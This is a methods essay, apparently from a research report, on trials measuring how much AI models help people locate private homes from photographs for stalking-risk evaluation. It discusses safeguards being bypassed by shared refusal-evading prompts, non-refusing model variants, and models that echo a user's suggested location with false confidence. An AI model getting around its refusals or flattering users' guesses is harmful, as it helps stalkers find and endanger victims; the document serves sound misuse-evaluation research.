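- General AI minus ordinary tools (9 points) is the uplift from the model.
- Specialised software minus ordinary tools (6 points) is the uplift from the program.
- General AI minus specialised software (3 points) is how much better novices do with the model than with the program. It doesn't show what they would gain from having both.
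- General AI minus no tools (14 points) combines the value of the web with the value of the model, and overstates the uplift by more than half.

Contests between chatbots and GeoGuessr players come closest to that last comparison, since the players can't search the web. Researchers can keep the group without tools small or leave it out, because it mainly shows how many homes people find from memory or by luck.

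The specialised group is worth including if the attacker could get the software. GeoSpy, later renamed Raven, was open to the public for months. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reports that some users asked for help stalking specific women. The founder pushed back against them, and the company closed public access after 404 Media contacted him. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* reports that the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department have since bought access. A study of stalkers had good reason to include GeoSpy while anyone could use it, but would now do better to use a service the public can still buy.

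GeoSpy's founder, Daniel Heinen, told Silverman (2025), in *AI-enabled geolocation*, that using a general language model for geolocation is "like using a chainsaw to do surgery versus a scalpel". Heinen sells a specialised tool, so a trial with both groups would be more convincing than his word. But specialised systems can do well without a general model. *Pinpoint* (2026) describes one that compares a photograph with stored internet pictures and street-level images, and that set new records on three standard test sets. Some of the capability would therefore remain if AI companies made their chatbots refuse to locate homes, and the specialised group's results would show how much.

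### Whether AI replaces image search or adds to it

A vision-language model might locate mostly the same homes as reverse image search, or it might locate different ones. Researchers can test this with a two-by-two design in which groups get reverse image search, AI, both, or neither. All four groups keep text search and maps. In the running example, novices locate 6% of homes with image search but no AI, and 15% with both. If they locate 3% with neither, researchers can judge how much the tools overlap from the share novices locate with AI but no image search. The table shows three possibilities for that share.

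| | Neither | Image search only | AI only | Both | Gain from AI without image search | Gain from AI with image search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI adds to image search | 3% | 6% | 12% | 15% | 9 points | 9 points |
| AI replaces image search | 3% | 6% | 15% | 15% | 12 points | 9 points |
| Each makes the other more useful | 3% | 6% | 8% | 15% | 5 points | 9 points |

The uplift over ordinary tools is 9 points in every row, so a trial with only two groups couldn't tell these cases apart. The difference between the last two columns is zero if AI simply adds to image search, negative if AI replaces it, and positive if each makes the other more useful. The main drawback of the design is that measuring this difference as precisely as the average gain from AI takes about four times as many participants.

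If a search company stopped its image search from matching pictures of homes, it would protect some people in the top row, but it would protect nobody in the middle row from a stalker with AI. A study that banned image search would overstate the uplift in the middle row (12 points instead of 9) and understate it by nearly half in the bottom row (5 points instead of 9).

Researchers have also varied the tools available to AI systems working alone. *LocationAgent* (2026) describes a system that can search by image and by text. Removing either tool made it less accurate, and removing image search had the larger effect. With text search alone, it did worse at finding the right city than the underlying model did on its own. The researchers attribute this to their instructions, which forbade guesses without evidence, and to vague searches such as "cities with supertall skyscrapers". In one example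 from *Where on Earth?* (2025), GPT-4o answered correctly from memory but wrongly when it could use the web.

Image search therefore seems to add something to a model, but this probably depends on the photograph. *GeoSearch* (2026), which combined a model with reverse image search, found no reliable matches for some pictures dominated by ordinary people, everyday objects or natural scenery. The photograph of the woman on her balcony could easily be one of these. Image search would not help with such pictures, whether or not people also had AI, whereas AI might replace it completely for famous buildings. Researchers should therefore report the two-by-two results separately for different types of photograph.

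Two of the four groups are hard to set up. Some models can search for images themselves, so researchers must switch this off for the novices who are supposed to have only AI. The novices with only image search may get AI without asking for it, because Google's AI-written summaries can appear when someone searches with an image, according to its *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

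### Bing against Bing Chat

Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir (2024), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation*, ran a randomised trial of geolocating images with and without a chatbot. They recruited 60 people on a university campus, with an average age of 25, and paid each a $5 coffee shop gift card. Half the participants used ordinary Microsoft Bing search, and the other half used Bing Chat, a chatbot powered by ChatGPT.

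Participants played six rounds of GeoGuess, an open-source game similar to GeoGuessr, on one screen and used their search tool on another. They could move around each Street View scene and had two minutes to place a pin on a world map. They scored more points for closer pins, up to 5,000. Everyone saw the same six scenes in the same order. The researchers told participants to use only the tool provided and not to search by image.

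The people with ordinary search did better, averaging 3,189 points per round compared with 2,725 for the chatbot users. The medians were further apart, at 4,712 and 3,637.5. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the difference at 501 points (p = 0.04). The groups scored about the same in the first four rounds. Both did badly in the last two, but the chatbot users did notably worse.

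Much of the difference seems to come from what the two tools returned. When participants looked up "Camuzzi gas del sur", a name visible in one scene, Bing Chat correctly replied that it was a gas distribution company in Argentina, while Bing search showed a map of the remote city of Ushuaia, which effectively solved the round. Chatbot users also gave up sooner, averaging 1.04 queries per round compared with 1.98 for search users. More than half of the chatbot users said it was hard to phrase their questions, and none followed the "Learn more" links that came with the answers.

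This was a reasonable test of the researchers' question, which was whether a chatbot is a better search engine. It doesn't measure uplift, because the chatbot users couldn't also use ordinary search. A real user would have had both, and could have asked the chatbot about the gas company and then looked it up on a map.

The ban on image search made both tools weaker. One search user complained that it was hard to look up a building's architecture without it. Chatbot users had to describe the scene in words, whereas someone with a vision-language model could upload it. The two-minute limit probably hurt chatbot users more, because they had to wait a few seconds for each reply and then read it. A pin within a few kilometres earned full points, so the scores don't measure whether users could find a specific home.

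The statistical evidence is also weaker than the p-value suggests. After assigning the groups, Wazzan and colleagues excluded five people who had never used their assigned search tool, leaving 29 with Bing and 26 with Bing Chat. If the groups started out equal, four of the five came from the chatbot group. People who ignore the tool may be strong players who don't need it or bored players who don't care. Including all five would reduce the gap from 464 points to 271 if they had averaged 4,500 points, or increase it to 621 if they had averaged 1,000. Researchers can avoid this problem by analyzing all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to.

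Each person also contributed six scores, but the reported model has no term for the person. It accounts for some rounds being harder than others but treats six scores from one good player as if they came from six people. If one person's scores in different rounds had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error would be about 22% larger and the p-value would rise to about 0.1.

The trial tested a chatbot that worked from typed descriptions, so it can't show what a 2026 model adds for a person who uploads a photograph. No later randomised trial of people geolocating with AI seems to have been published. More recent studies, such as Georgia Tech's contest with GeoGuessr champions, have mostly compared people against models instead of giving people models to use.

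### AI inside the search engine

Keeping each group to its assigned tools is difficult, and the most detailed advice on how to do it comes from interviews that Paskov and colleagues conducted in July and August 2025. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 worked at institutions in the United States and only one at an AI company. The interviewees' recommendations are based on experience, and few have been properly tested.

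Google Search makes it hard to keep AI away from the control group, because Google treats AI Overviews as a core feature that users can't turn off. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) describes two workarounds that avoid much of the AI but not all of it.

Google also keeps changing how much AI it shows. In August 2026 it tested showing longer AI answers by default (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses*). By November it was testing removing AI Mode from the search bar (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*). Steele (2026), in *Google spent months pushing AI mode*, describes a user who found a version without AI Mode in a private browsing window. Two control participants could therefore have different tools at the same time. Availability can also vary by country. When AI Mode won Bellingcat's test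 in August 2025, it was available only in India, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to GIJN.

Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which shows only text links. This is easy to set up, but participants have to remember to click the tab. The tab also hides Google's other special features, not just AI. If those include maps, the control group would lose what helped Bing users find Ushuaia. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a stricter approach. The researchers gave participants laptops and phones, and used firewalls on the devices and the network to block AI Overviews and chatbot websites. A geolocation study could do the same while leaving maps and image search available.

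A control group that searches without AI is a little artificial, because hardly anyone searches that way at home. In an invented example, novices locate 6% of homes with AI-free search, 10% with ordinary Google, including its AI features, and 15% with a new model. The new model's uplift is nine percentage points over AI-free search and five over ordinary Google. The first figure is useful to a legislator considering rules for all chatbots, and the second to a company about to release one more model. If researchers can run both control groups, the four-point difference between them shows how much the AI already in search contributes. They should also save every results page so they can check what participants saw.

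### Control participants who use AI anyway

Some members of the control group may secretly use a chatbot, which makes the model look less useful, and therefore safer, than it is. Suppose 20% of the control group uses the model and benefits as much as the treatment group. In the running example, the control group's success rate rises from 6% to 7.8%, and the measured uplift falls from 9 points to 7.2.

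If researchers know how many people cheated, they can correct for it by dividing the measured uplift by the difference in AI use between the groups. Here, 100% of one group and 20% of the other used AI, so the corrected uplift is 7.2/0.8, or 9 points. But if only half of the cheaters admit it, the difference appears to be 0.9, and the corrected uplift is 7.2/0.9, or 8 points. The calculation also assumes that cheaters benefit as much from AI as other people, which may be wrong if they are more motivated than average.

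The interviewees suggested several ways to limit contamination:

- Give participants restricted laptops, or block AI sites on the network.
- Log what the control group does and remove people who break the rules.
- After the study, offer an amnesty in which people can admit to using AI without losing their pay.
- Keep the groups apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting them from different places.
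- Pay people in a way that doesn't reward cheating.

The laboratory trial used several of these measures. Its two groups worked in separate rooms. The researchers blocked email and messaging apps, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. In an exit survey, four of the 76 control participants reported using AI tools in at most a quarter of their sessions. Excluding these four did not change any conclusion. Even if they had used AI all the time, they would have reduced the measured uplift by only about 5%, provided the other 72 were telling the truth.

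Zhang and colleagues logged every request to the models on their platform, but acknowledge that participants might have used AI elsewhere. This is a particular problem for geolocation, because anyone with a phone can photograph the screen and ask a chatbot about it in seconds. For novices, the best solution is to run the sessions in person and lock their phones away.

Experts' tools are harder to control, since experts should use their own computers and subscriptions, and a researcher can hardly install a firewall on a newsroom's network. Researchers can probably ask for no more than a recording of the investigator's screen. Even an honest expert may already have learned from AI. Georgia Tech's champion, Radu Casapu, said that competing against a model had improved his skill and made his practice more methodical. Researchers can't undo this learning, but they can ask experts about it.

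Geolocation allows an unusual check for chatbot use in the control group. Researchers can run the main chatbots on every photograph in advance and record their wrong answers. If a control participant's pin is in the wrong city and within a few metres of a chatbot's wrong answer, the match is probably not a coincidence. The participant could have misread a sign the same way the chatbot did, so a single match proves little, but several from one person would be hard to explain without chatbot use.

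Removing cheats from the analysis breaks the randomisation, just as dropping people who ignored their search tool does. People who cheat may be more determined or better with computers, and similar people in the AI group stay in. The main result should include everyone, with a second result that leaves out known cheats.

### Models that change during the study

Paskov and colleagues think the problem most specific to AI is that the model, unlike a drug, can change during a trial. Participants use the model together with hidden instructions, safety filters and tools such as web search, so a change to any of these can also affect the results.

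Two biology trials added newly released models while they were running. The laboratory trial gave participants GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before it ended. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their data collection, but only 11% of participants used it, and they found no significant effect on the results. Adding new models is realistic, because an attacker would also switch to a better one, but the results then reflect a mixture of models that people are unlikely to use again.

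The damage from a model update during a study depends on which participants it affects. If everyone in the AI group gets the new version at the same point in the study, the comparison with the control group is still fair, and the measured uplift is an average over the old and new versions. If some participants have the new version while others still have the old one, it is hard to separate differences between people from differences between models. This can happen even in a trial with short sessions. If researchers test novices in April and experts in June, the effect of an update in May could look like a difference in skill.

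The interviewees' main remedy is a fixed model version that the developer guarantees will remain available until the study ends. The developer also needs to identify the whole configuration, because a model that can no longer zoom in on pictures may be much worse at geolocation even if nothing else changes. Researchers who can't get a guarantee should at least check for changes, for example by giving the model the same 20 photographs every morning and comparing the answers, allowing for some random variation. They should also schedule a mix of novices, experts and control participants on every day of the study, so that an update to the model or to Google affects the groups as evenly as possible.

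A study that fixes the model version may give precise results about a model the public can no longer use. This would have happened to a study that kept access to o4-mini-high after OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025. The problem matters less for a release decision if the developer tests the exact version it plans to release.

### Models that refuse

A model may refuse to work out the location of someone's home from a photograph. Researchers can test the model as released or a version that doesn't refuse. In an invented example, novices locate 6% of homes with ordinary tools, 11% with the released model and 15% with the non-refusing version. The uplift is 5 percentage points for the released model and 9 for the non-refusing one, so refusals prevent 4 of the 9 points of uplift.

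The result for the released model shows what people could do with it now. This is useful to a charity advising people on which photographs to post, or a regulator checking whether a company's safeguards work. But the result may not last, because once someone shares a prompt that gets past the refusals, the uplift could rise from 5 points towards 9 without any change to the model.

The result from the non-refusing model shows how much the model could help with misuse if its safeguards failed. A company needs this result when deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It is also the more relevant figure for models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them to stop refusing. It would overstate what the public can do with a well-protected chatbot.

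In the laboratory trial, the researchers turned off the safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. They still warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because people will get better at using the models and combine them with other tools. The model itself may also still refuse some requests when the classifiers are off.

Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and they counted refusals as zero when scoring models alone on a long virology task. But a person's attempt doesn't end when the model refuses. The researchers argue that a refusal is often less effective as a safeguard than a plausible wrong answer, because a determined user will recognise the refusal and look elsewhere. A novice who gets a refusal after ten seconds can go back to image search, while one who gets the wrong suburb might spend the whole evening searching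 there. Researchers should therefore score whatever location the participant finally submits and keep every attempt that involved a refusal, because dropping those attempts would remove the effect of the safeguards from the result.

The best design randomly assigns the refusing and non-refusing versions of the model within the same trial, to both novices and experts, which avoids the ambiguity in OpenAI's biology trial. This requires a third group and a developer willing to supply the non-refusing model. If the budget allows only one version, researchers should choose it based on the decision the study will inform, and the report should state which version participants used.

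### Participants who know which group they are in

Chatbots have no equivalent of the placebo used in drug trials, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so participants know whether they have AI. Those who have it may try harder because they expect it to work, while those who don't may feel they were given the less interesting part of the study and give up early. Both reactions would increase the measured uplift.

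Expectations can also change during a study. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping. Control participants who increasingly feel they are missing out may lose motivation, although the two groups in this trial reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout.

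Paskov and colleagues argue that researchers have to choose whether to treat expectations as a distortion or as part of realistic AI use. For misuse, there is a good case for the second view. An acquaintance who would never have searched satellite imagery may try because he believes a chatbot can do it, and the harm to the victim is just as real. But researchers should try to keep expectations equal if they want to compare two models or find out what a model itself contributes.

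Researchers can give two groups AI but make one group's model much weaker, without telling participants which model they have. The difference between these groups then depends much less on whether people believe in AI, at least until the weak model's mistakes become obvious. The weak-model group would need to be an extra group, because novices with a weak model can't replace a control group with ordinary tools. A cheaper option is to advertise the study as a comparison of search tools and give everyone the same amount of training on the tools they will use. Researchers can also ask participants before the first photograph how well they expect to do, and record how long they keep trying.

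The people who mark the answers, at least, don't have to know who had AI. The laboratory trial gave participants code names such as "Wise Wolf" and used two couriers to carry samples to staff who didn't know which group had produced them. In a geolocation study, a computer can measure the distance between a participant's answer and the true location without any information about the participant.

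## Choosing the photographs and scoring the answers

Researchers must decide which photographs people should try to locate and how close an answer must be to the true location to count as a success. These decisions are harder than calculating an answer's distance from the true location, and either one can change the measured uplift as much as a new model would.

### The mix of photographs

In the running example, novices locate 6% of homes without AI and 15% with it. Suppose that their success depends on the type of photograph as follows (all figures invented):

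| What the photograph shows | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmark | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| City street | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| Suburb | 4% | 11% | 7 points |
| Inside of a home | 1% | 3% | 2 points |

If a quarter of the photographs show streets, half show suburbs and a quarter show interiors, the averages are 6% and 15%, as before. With 80% landmarks and 20% streets, the averages would be 59% and 67%. The uplift would be about the same, at 8 points, but novices would seem able to find most homes by themselves. With 20% landmarks and 80% streets, the averages would be 26% and 43%, and the uplift would nearly double to 17 points.

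Public test sets differ at least this much. GPT-4.1 placed 61% of the social-media-like photographs within a kilometre in the tests by Grainge and colleagues, but only 11.6% of a set of street-view pictures within 100 kilometres. About 85% of the social-media-like pictures contained text, which probably explains much of the difference. Street-view pictures are also a poor substitute for a victim's own photographs because, as *LocationAgent* points out, they differ in perspective, composition and quality.

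Landmarks can get into a photograph set by accident. For *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected street-level pictures from 30 cities and tried to avoid the most famous places. An early version of their program went through the candidates in order of fame until it had three per city, so it mostly chose tourist sights such as the Brandenburg Gate. Shuffling the candidates fixed this. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a set of 525 outdoor photographs. The researchers gave each picture a landmark score, discarded those above 0.75, and sorted the rest into natural, urban, residential and human-centred scenes. An uplift study could keep a few landmarks for comparison, but it should report them separately.

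Neither that set nor DoxBench includes photographs taken inside private homes, although the man in Tokyo studied his victim's curtains and police software can match a room to a rental listing. Luo and colleagues left these photographs out because they thought collecting them would violate privacy laws and ethical standards. This objection seems much weaker if residents photograph their own living rooms and agree to the study.

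Researchers should also sort the photographs by how much ordinary tools reveal. Two people outside the trial could spend ten minutes on each photograph and decide whether image search finds the building, whether the photograph contains words worth looking up, or neither. The uplift for photographs in the "neither" category is the most relevant to a woman who is careful about what she posts. If the researchers publish the results for each category, readers can recalculate the average for a different mix of photographs.

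### Why the photographs should be new

A published photograph and its location may be in a model's training data. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) gives this as one reason for building new test sets instead of using the popular Flickr sets Im2GPS3k and YFCC4k. Web search causes a similar problem. The street-level questions in *Where on Earth?* came from public videos that explain the solution step by step, so a participant with a browser might find the answer without doing any geolocation.

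It is less clear how much memorisation inflates scores in practice. Mao and colleagues compared rounds from broadcast GeoGuessr finals with 80 locations they chose themselves. Most models did better on the new locations, so there was no sign that they had memorised the broadcasts. New photographs are still worth using because they remove doubt about memorisation and are cheap compared with the rest of a trial.

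They also stop geolocation programs from recognising the photographer instead of the place. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that specialised programs partly do this, because people tend to use the same camera, frame their pictures in similar ways and return to the same areas. In four of the five public test sets checked, between 56% and 98% of the test pictures came from people whose other pictures were in the reference data, which the programs learn from or search. When the researchers rebuilt the reference data for one street-view set so that it shared no photographers with the test pictures, a program called PLONK named the right country for 47% of the pictures, down from 73%. Removing the same number of pictures at random changed the accuracy of the three programs tested by about one percentage point at most.

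PLONK dropped from first to fourth place, and two general models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, took the top two. A trial that used the original set could therefore conclude that specialised software is more dangerous than a chatbot when the opposite is true for most victims. (For a victim who has uploaded hundreds of pictures with their locations, recognising the photographer is a real risk.)

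The fifth set, Im2GPS3k, had no such overlap, but only 198 people took its 2,997 pictures, and ten of them took about a third. New photographs can have the same weakness. The manually collected pictures in *Not Where You Think* came from only eight people, all members of one research group. For an uplift study, 60 volunteers with two photographs each would be much better than six with 20 each. The photographs should also show different homes, because Zhang and Wang found that pictures of the same site are nearly duplicates and lead to the same errors.

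Volunteers can take the pictures on their own phones, much as they would for social media, and must agree never to post them. Participants can still find other people's pictures of the same building, such as a letting agent's advertisement, as they could in a real case. The researchers copy each picture's coordinates to a separate file, check them by hand against a map, and remove the metadata from the version that participants see.

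Researchers also have to check what is visible in the pictures. Among 429 candidates, Zhang and Wang found nine on which a vehicle's camera had printed GPS coordinates. An AI model flagged six of the nine, and a human reviewer excluded eight, one only because of the model's warning. Both missed the ninth, which was left out of the test only by chance.

Testing the photographs on search engines and chatbots beforehand gives copies to the companies that run them. Researchers should use accounts whose terms rule out training on uploads, and run these tests shortly before the trial.

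### Pilot trials

A photograph that everyone can locate, or that no one can, cannot be used to measure uplift. Photographs that no one can locate are common in public sets. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data*, cite an estimate that they make up as much as 35% of Im2GPS3k. The researchers ran a free guessing game that collected 25 million answers from about 740,000 users, which let them identify locations that were too easy or had no usable clues.

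The pilot for an uplift study has to be small, so researchers can easily discard good photographs. If each novice has a 6% chance of locating a home, ten novices will all fail 54% of the time, whereas ten experts with a 40% chance each will all fail only 0.6% of the time. Researchers should therefore drop a photograph as impossible only if the experts also fail, and as too easy only if nearly every novice without AI succeeds. People from the pilot must not take part in the main trial.

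The researchers should not select photographs by whether a model can locate them. *Where on Earth?* describes using AI models to filter 8,041 game locations down to 680, partly by removing easy ones. This makes sense for a difficult test of models, but in an uplift study it would remove many of the photographs AI helps with most.

Dropping photographs that no one can locate raises all the success rates. If these make up 35% of a stalker's pictures, an uplift of nine percentage points on the rest is only about six points over the whole collection. The report should give the number of photographs the pilot removed, so that readers can make this correction.

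### Game points and bits

GeoGuessr does not publish its scoring rule, but Mao and colleagues use a formula from earlier research and players' analyses:

S = 5000 · exp(−10d/D)

Here d is the error distance and D is the diagonal of the map, about 14,917 kilometres for the whole world. The score halves with every 1,034 kilometres of error. Song and colleagues use a slightly larger constant, equivalent to a D of 18,050 kilometres, which changes the score very little when the error is small.

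DoxBench instead measures how much an answer narrows the search. If an attacker starts with all the land on Earth and ends with a circle whose radius is the error distance, the gain in bits is the number of times the search area has halved. The next table compares the two measures for single answers.

| Error distance | Area of the circle | Game points | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 0.008 km² | 4,999.8 | 34.1 |
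| 564 m | 1 km² | 4,998.1 | 27.1 |
| 5 km | 79 km² | 4,983.3 | 20.8 |
| 50 km | 7,854 km² | 4,835.2 | 14.2 |

The game scores for errors of 50 metres and five kilometres differ by only 0.3%, so a group that finds more homes can have a lower average score. For example, a group whose answers are all five kilometres off finds no homes but averages 4,983 points. Another group that finds 15 homes in 100 to within 50 metres and misses the rest by 20 kilometres averages only 4,943.

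Bits distinguish much better between short distances. For a whole set of photographs, Luo and colleagues calculate

bits = H + V · log₂(A / (π · m · a))

where V is the share of photographs with a usable answer, A is the Earth's land area (148 million square kilometres), m is the median error and a is the mean error. H is −V·log₂V − (1−V)·log₂(1−V), which represents the information in whether the model answers at all. Its highest possible value is one bit, when the model answers half the time.

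For example, GPT-5 answered 78.4% of the photographs, with a median error of 4.35 kilometres and a mean of 11.26. The circle's area is then 154 square kilometres, which corresponds to 19.9 bits. Multiplying by 0.784 gives 15.6, and adding H, about 0.75, gives 16.3 bits. Luo and colleagues multiply their results by 100 to make comparison easier, so they report the score as 1,633.87, also labelled as bits.

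The formula makes some generous assumptions. It uses H, the most that the act of answering could reveal, but the true amount is probably close to zero because a refusal reveals little about where a picture was taken. It also assumes that the attacker knows how large a circle to search, although a model's answer doesn't come with its error distance.

More seriously, many vague answers can outweigh a few exact ones. In DoxBench, GPT-4o scored 3.9 bits and the online workers scored 13.1, yet both placed 6.0% of the photographs within 564 metres. The workers scored far higher because they nearly always answered, though usually with the wrong part of the city. The starting point is also wrong for many attackers. An acquaintance who knows the victim lives in a city of 1,000 square kilometres already has 17.2 bits, more than GPT-5's average for the whole set.

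### Success within a harm threshold

The main outcome should be the share of photographs for which the participant's final answer falls within the harm threshold. This measures what a victim would care about, and a few wild guesses cannot distort it.

DoxBench uses California's legal limit of 564 metres. Using the same limit makes studies easier to compare, but legislators did not choose it as the distance within which a stranger could find a particular home. In a suburb with 1,000 homes per square kilometre, a circle with that radius contains about 1,000 homes, while one with a 50-metre radius contains about eight.

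For most homes, 50 metres is a sensible main threshold. It roughly means the right building or one of its neighbours, and a stalker with a photograph of the outside could tell which. A wider threshold might be better for isolated farmhouses, and in a tower block even an exact location leaves dozens of possible homes. The researchers should fix the main threshold before they see any results. They should also report success within 250 and 564 metres, because some attackers, like the man in Tokyo, can finish the search on foot.

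Participants should mark their answer on a map instead of typing an address. Zhang and Wang found four faults in scoring that used software to convert place names into coordinates, and one had reversed their main result. The instructions should ask for the camera's location, or for the home's location if the photograph shows the home from a distance.

Median error is a useful second outcome because it shows whether people are getting closer even when they miss the threshold. The mean is much less useful because some completely wrong answers can push it far above the median. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports this problem, with a mean error of 681 kilometres for the best model. Researchers can treat a missing answer as further away than any answer given, so that people don't improve their scores by skipping difficult photographs.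 The third outcome is time, measured as the share of homes located by each half-hour mark.

### Confidence and false identifications

An attacker also has to know when an answer is right. Under the game's formula any guess scores more than no answer, so participants have no reason to admit that they don't know. A stalker who acts on every guess will mostly waste his time, and he may frighten or hurt people who have nothing to do with his victim.

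Researchers can ask participants how likely each final answer is to be within 50 metres and whether they would act on it as the right home. A false identification is an answer that the participant would act on but that is more than 50 metres off. In this invented extension of the running example, each column covers 100 photographs.

| | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would act, and the answer is right | 5 | 14 |
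| Would act, but the answer is wrong | 5 | 26 |
| Would not act | 90 | 60 |

In each group, one of the answers that participants would not act on is right, which gives the usual totals of 6 and 15 right answers. AI helps novices find nine more homes, but it also leads them to 21 more wrong ones. Without AI, half of the answers they would act on are right, compared with 35% with AI. Researchers should report the numbers of right and wrong homes separately rather than subtract one from the other, because a stranger who opens the door to a stalker is an additional victim.

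The usual way to score a stated probability is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the probability and x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if the participant was 90% sure of it, but only 0.01 if they gave it a 10% chance of being right. When correct answers are rare, people can score well without knowing which of their answers are right. For example, a novice who says 6% every time would average 0.056 in the control group. Researchers should also check how often people were right when they said 80% or more. A small bonus for correct identifications, with a deduction for false ones, would discourage participants from claiming to be sure of everything.

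People are not good at noticing when an AI model is too confident. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 252 people, who judged whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and then made a final decision. The AI was a program with prepared answers. It was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

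The table shows the first experiment, in which participants received no feedback.

| Average stated confidence | Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Noticed the mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 30% | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 11.9 points | 28% | – |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 41% | 26% |

The advice was equally accurate in all three groups, but a ten-point error in stated confidence removed about 40% of its benefit. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. About three quarters then recognised the problem. Participants with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, and accuracy improved no more than before.

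Li and colleagues also report a "disuse rate" of 73% even for the AI with accurate confidence, but this overstates how often participants rejected correct advice. They count every task in which a participant did not switch to the AI's correct answer, and the figures make sense only if this includes people who had already chosen it. An uplift study should calculate the rate only for photographs on which the participant and the model initially disagreed.

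Choosing between three cities is much easier than finding a house, and participants had no way to check the AI's answer. A novice with Street View can look at the suggested address, which might prevent many false identifications. But real models' confidence may be less reliable than a steady ten-point error. *TimeSpot* (2026) reports that all the models tested were systematically overconfident, with a larger gap between confidence and accuracy for countries than for continents. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that when parts of a small model's reasoning were changed, its confidence in what it saw barely moved in about two thirds of cases. Training intended to improve the confidence scores made them even less responsive.

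Asking a model to check an answer is unreliable. Zhang and Wang gave five models a photograph and a claimed location, and asked whether the picture was taken within 150 metres of it. They measured performance with d′, which is zero for guessing. A d′ of 1 would mean, for example, accepting 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. None of the models reached a d′ of 1 at the precision needed to confirm a driver's drop-off. When they accepted a false claim, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 84% of cases. In a related test, the models often repeated a place the user had mentioned, especially when the picture had few readable clues. A novice who suggests a street may therefore get the same street back and take it as confirmation.

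Researchers can use screen recordings to measure whether participants check their answers. For each answer that a participant would act on, they can record whether the participant first compared the photograph with street-level or satellite imagery, and whether this led them to drop a wrong suggestion or a right one. Adding a few photographs that proved impossible to locate in the pilot would show how often participants are sure of an answer they have no way of knowing. Researchers would leave these photographs out of the main success rate. Adding a short task with true and false addresses, like the one Zhang and Wang gave the models, would show how well participants can check a suspected home address. Researchers should score true and false addresses separately, because a participant who accepts every address would score well if most of them were true.

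### Consent, debriefing and publication

The residents take the largest risk, because strangers will try to find their homes and some will succeed. Everyone in the household and anyone recognisable in the pictures should agree. They can withdraw a photograph at any time, but the consent form has to state that this won't make participants forget an address they have already found. People who have been stalked or threatened should not volunteer their homes.

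One way to reduce the risk is to use photographs from residents who are about to move and start the trial after they leave, provided the next occupants agree. A university could also offer empty staff housing. Holiday flats would be easy to book, but image search would find too many of them because they are advertised online.

Luo and colleagues avoided most of these problems by photographing themselves and staging the scenes. Their institution did not class the work as research on human subjects. An uplift trial would still need ethics review because it studies its participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that approval, experiments and analysis could take weeks to months, and recommends watching participants directly, for safety as well as for data. In a geolocation trial, supervision would mainly stop people from saving the photographs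 or contacting a household. Participants should work on the researchers' computers, see no names, and promise not to visit or share any location. These measures also protect neighbours, who have not consented and might be wrongly identified.

Some useful designs involve hiding something from participants, such as that some photographs are impossible to locate or that the model they are using is not the best one. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew in advance that they would talk to a chatbot and that researchers might analyse the conversations, but not which strategies the chatbot would use. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception and the reasons for it, and let people withdraw their data. A geolocation study could do the same, but its debriefing should not reveal which answers were right, since that would confirm people's addresses.

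Participants will also leave with some practice at finding homes from photographs. A single evening session adds little to what free guides already teach, but weeks of training add more, and researchers can't reliably screen out everyone who might misuse the skill. Researchers can at least avoid teaching ways around a model's refusals, and end the session by advising participants on protecting their own photographs.

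The researchers can safely publish their scoring code, the results for each type of photograph, and general findings about which clues reveal a home's location. Those findings could help a stalker a little, but people deciding what to post need them more. The photographs, coordinates, chat logs and any prompts that defeated a safeguard should stay private. Zhang and Wang released coordinates and image identifiers instead of the pictures, which is reasonable for public streets but would reveal where people live in a study of homes. DoxBench is available online, so future models may train on it. An unpublished set would remain usable for testing the next model, and outside researchers could check the results by visiting the team and working on its computers.

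## Sample size and statistical analysis

If 34 novices each try to locate ten photographs, the trial has 340 answers, but these provide less information than single answers from 340 people, because a novice with sharp eyes will do better than average on most of the ten. The photographs cause a similar problem. One with a readable street sign helps everyone who sees it, and if there are only ten photographs, it could noticeably change the result. The Bing Chat trial by Wazzan and colleagues allowed for differences between scenes but not between people, so its result looked more certain than it was.

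### A model of people and photographs

Researchers can allow for both kinds of difference with a logistic model. Let p be the chance that a particular person locates a particular photograph within the harm threshold. Then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·AI + c·Expert + d·AI·Expert + u + v + w·AI

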